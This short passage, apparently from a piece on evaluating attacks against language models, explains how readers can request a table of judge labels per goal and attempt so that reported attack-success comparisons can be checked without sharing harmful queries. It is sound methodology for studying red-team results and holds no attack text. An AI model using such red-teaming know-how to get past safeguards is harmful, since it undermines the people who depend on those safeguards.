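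When readers can't correct the comparison from the reported figures, they can ask the tester for a table with one row per goal and one column per attempt, with the judge's label in each cell and a mark where a run ended. For 100 goals and five attempts per goal, the table has 500 cells. It contains no harmful text, so the tester can share it even if the queries and answers must stay private.
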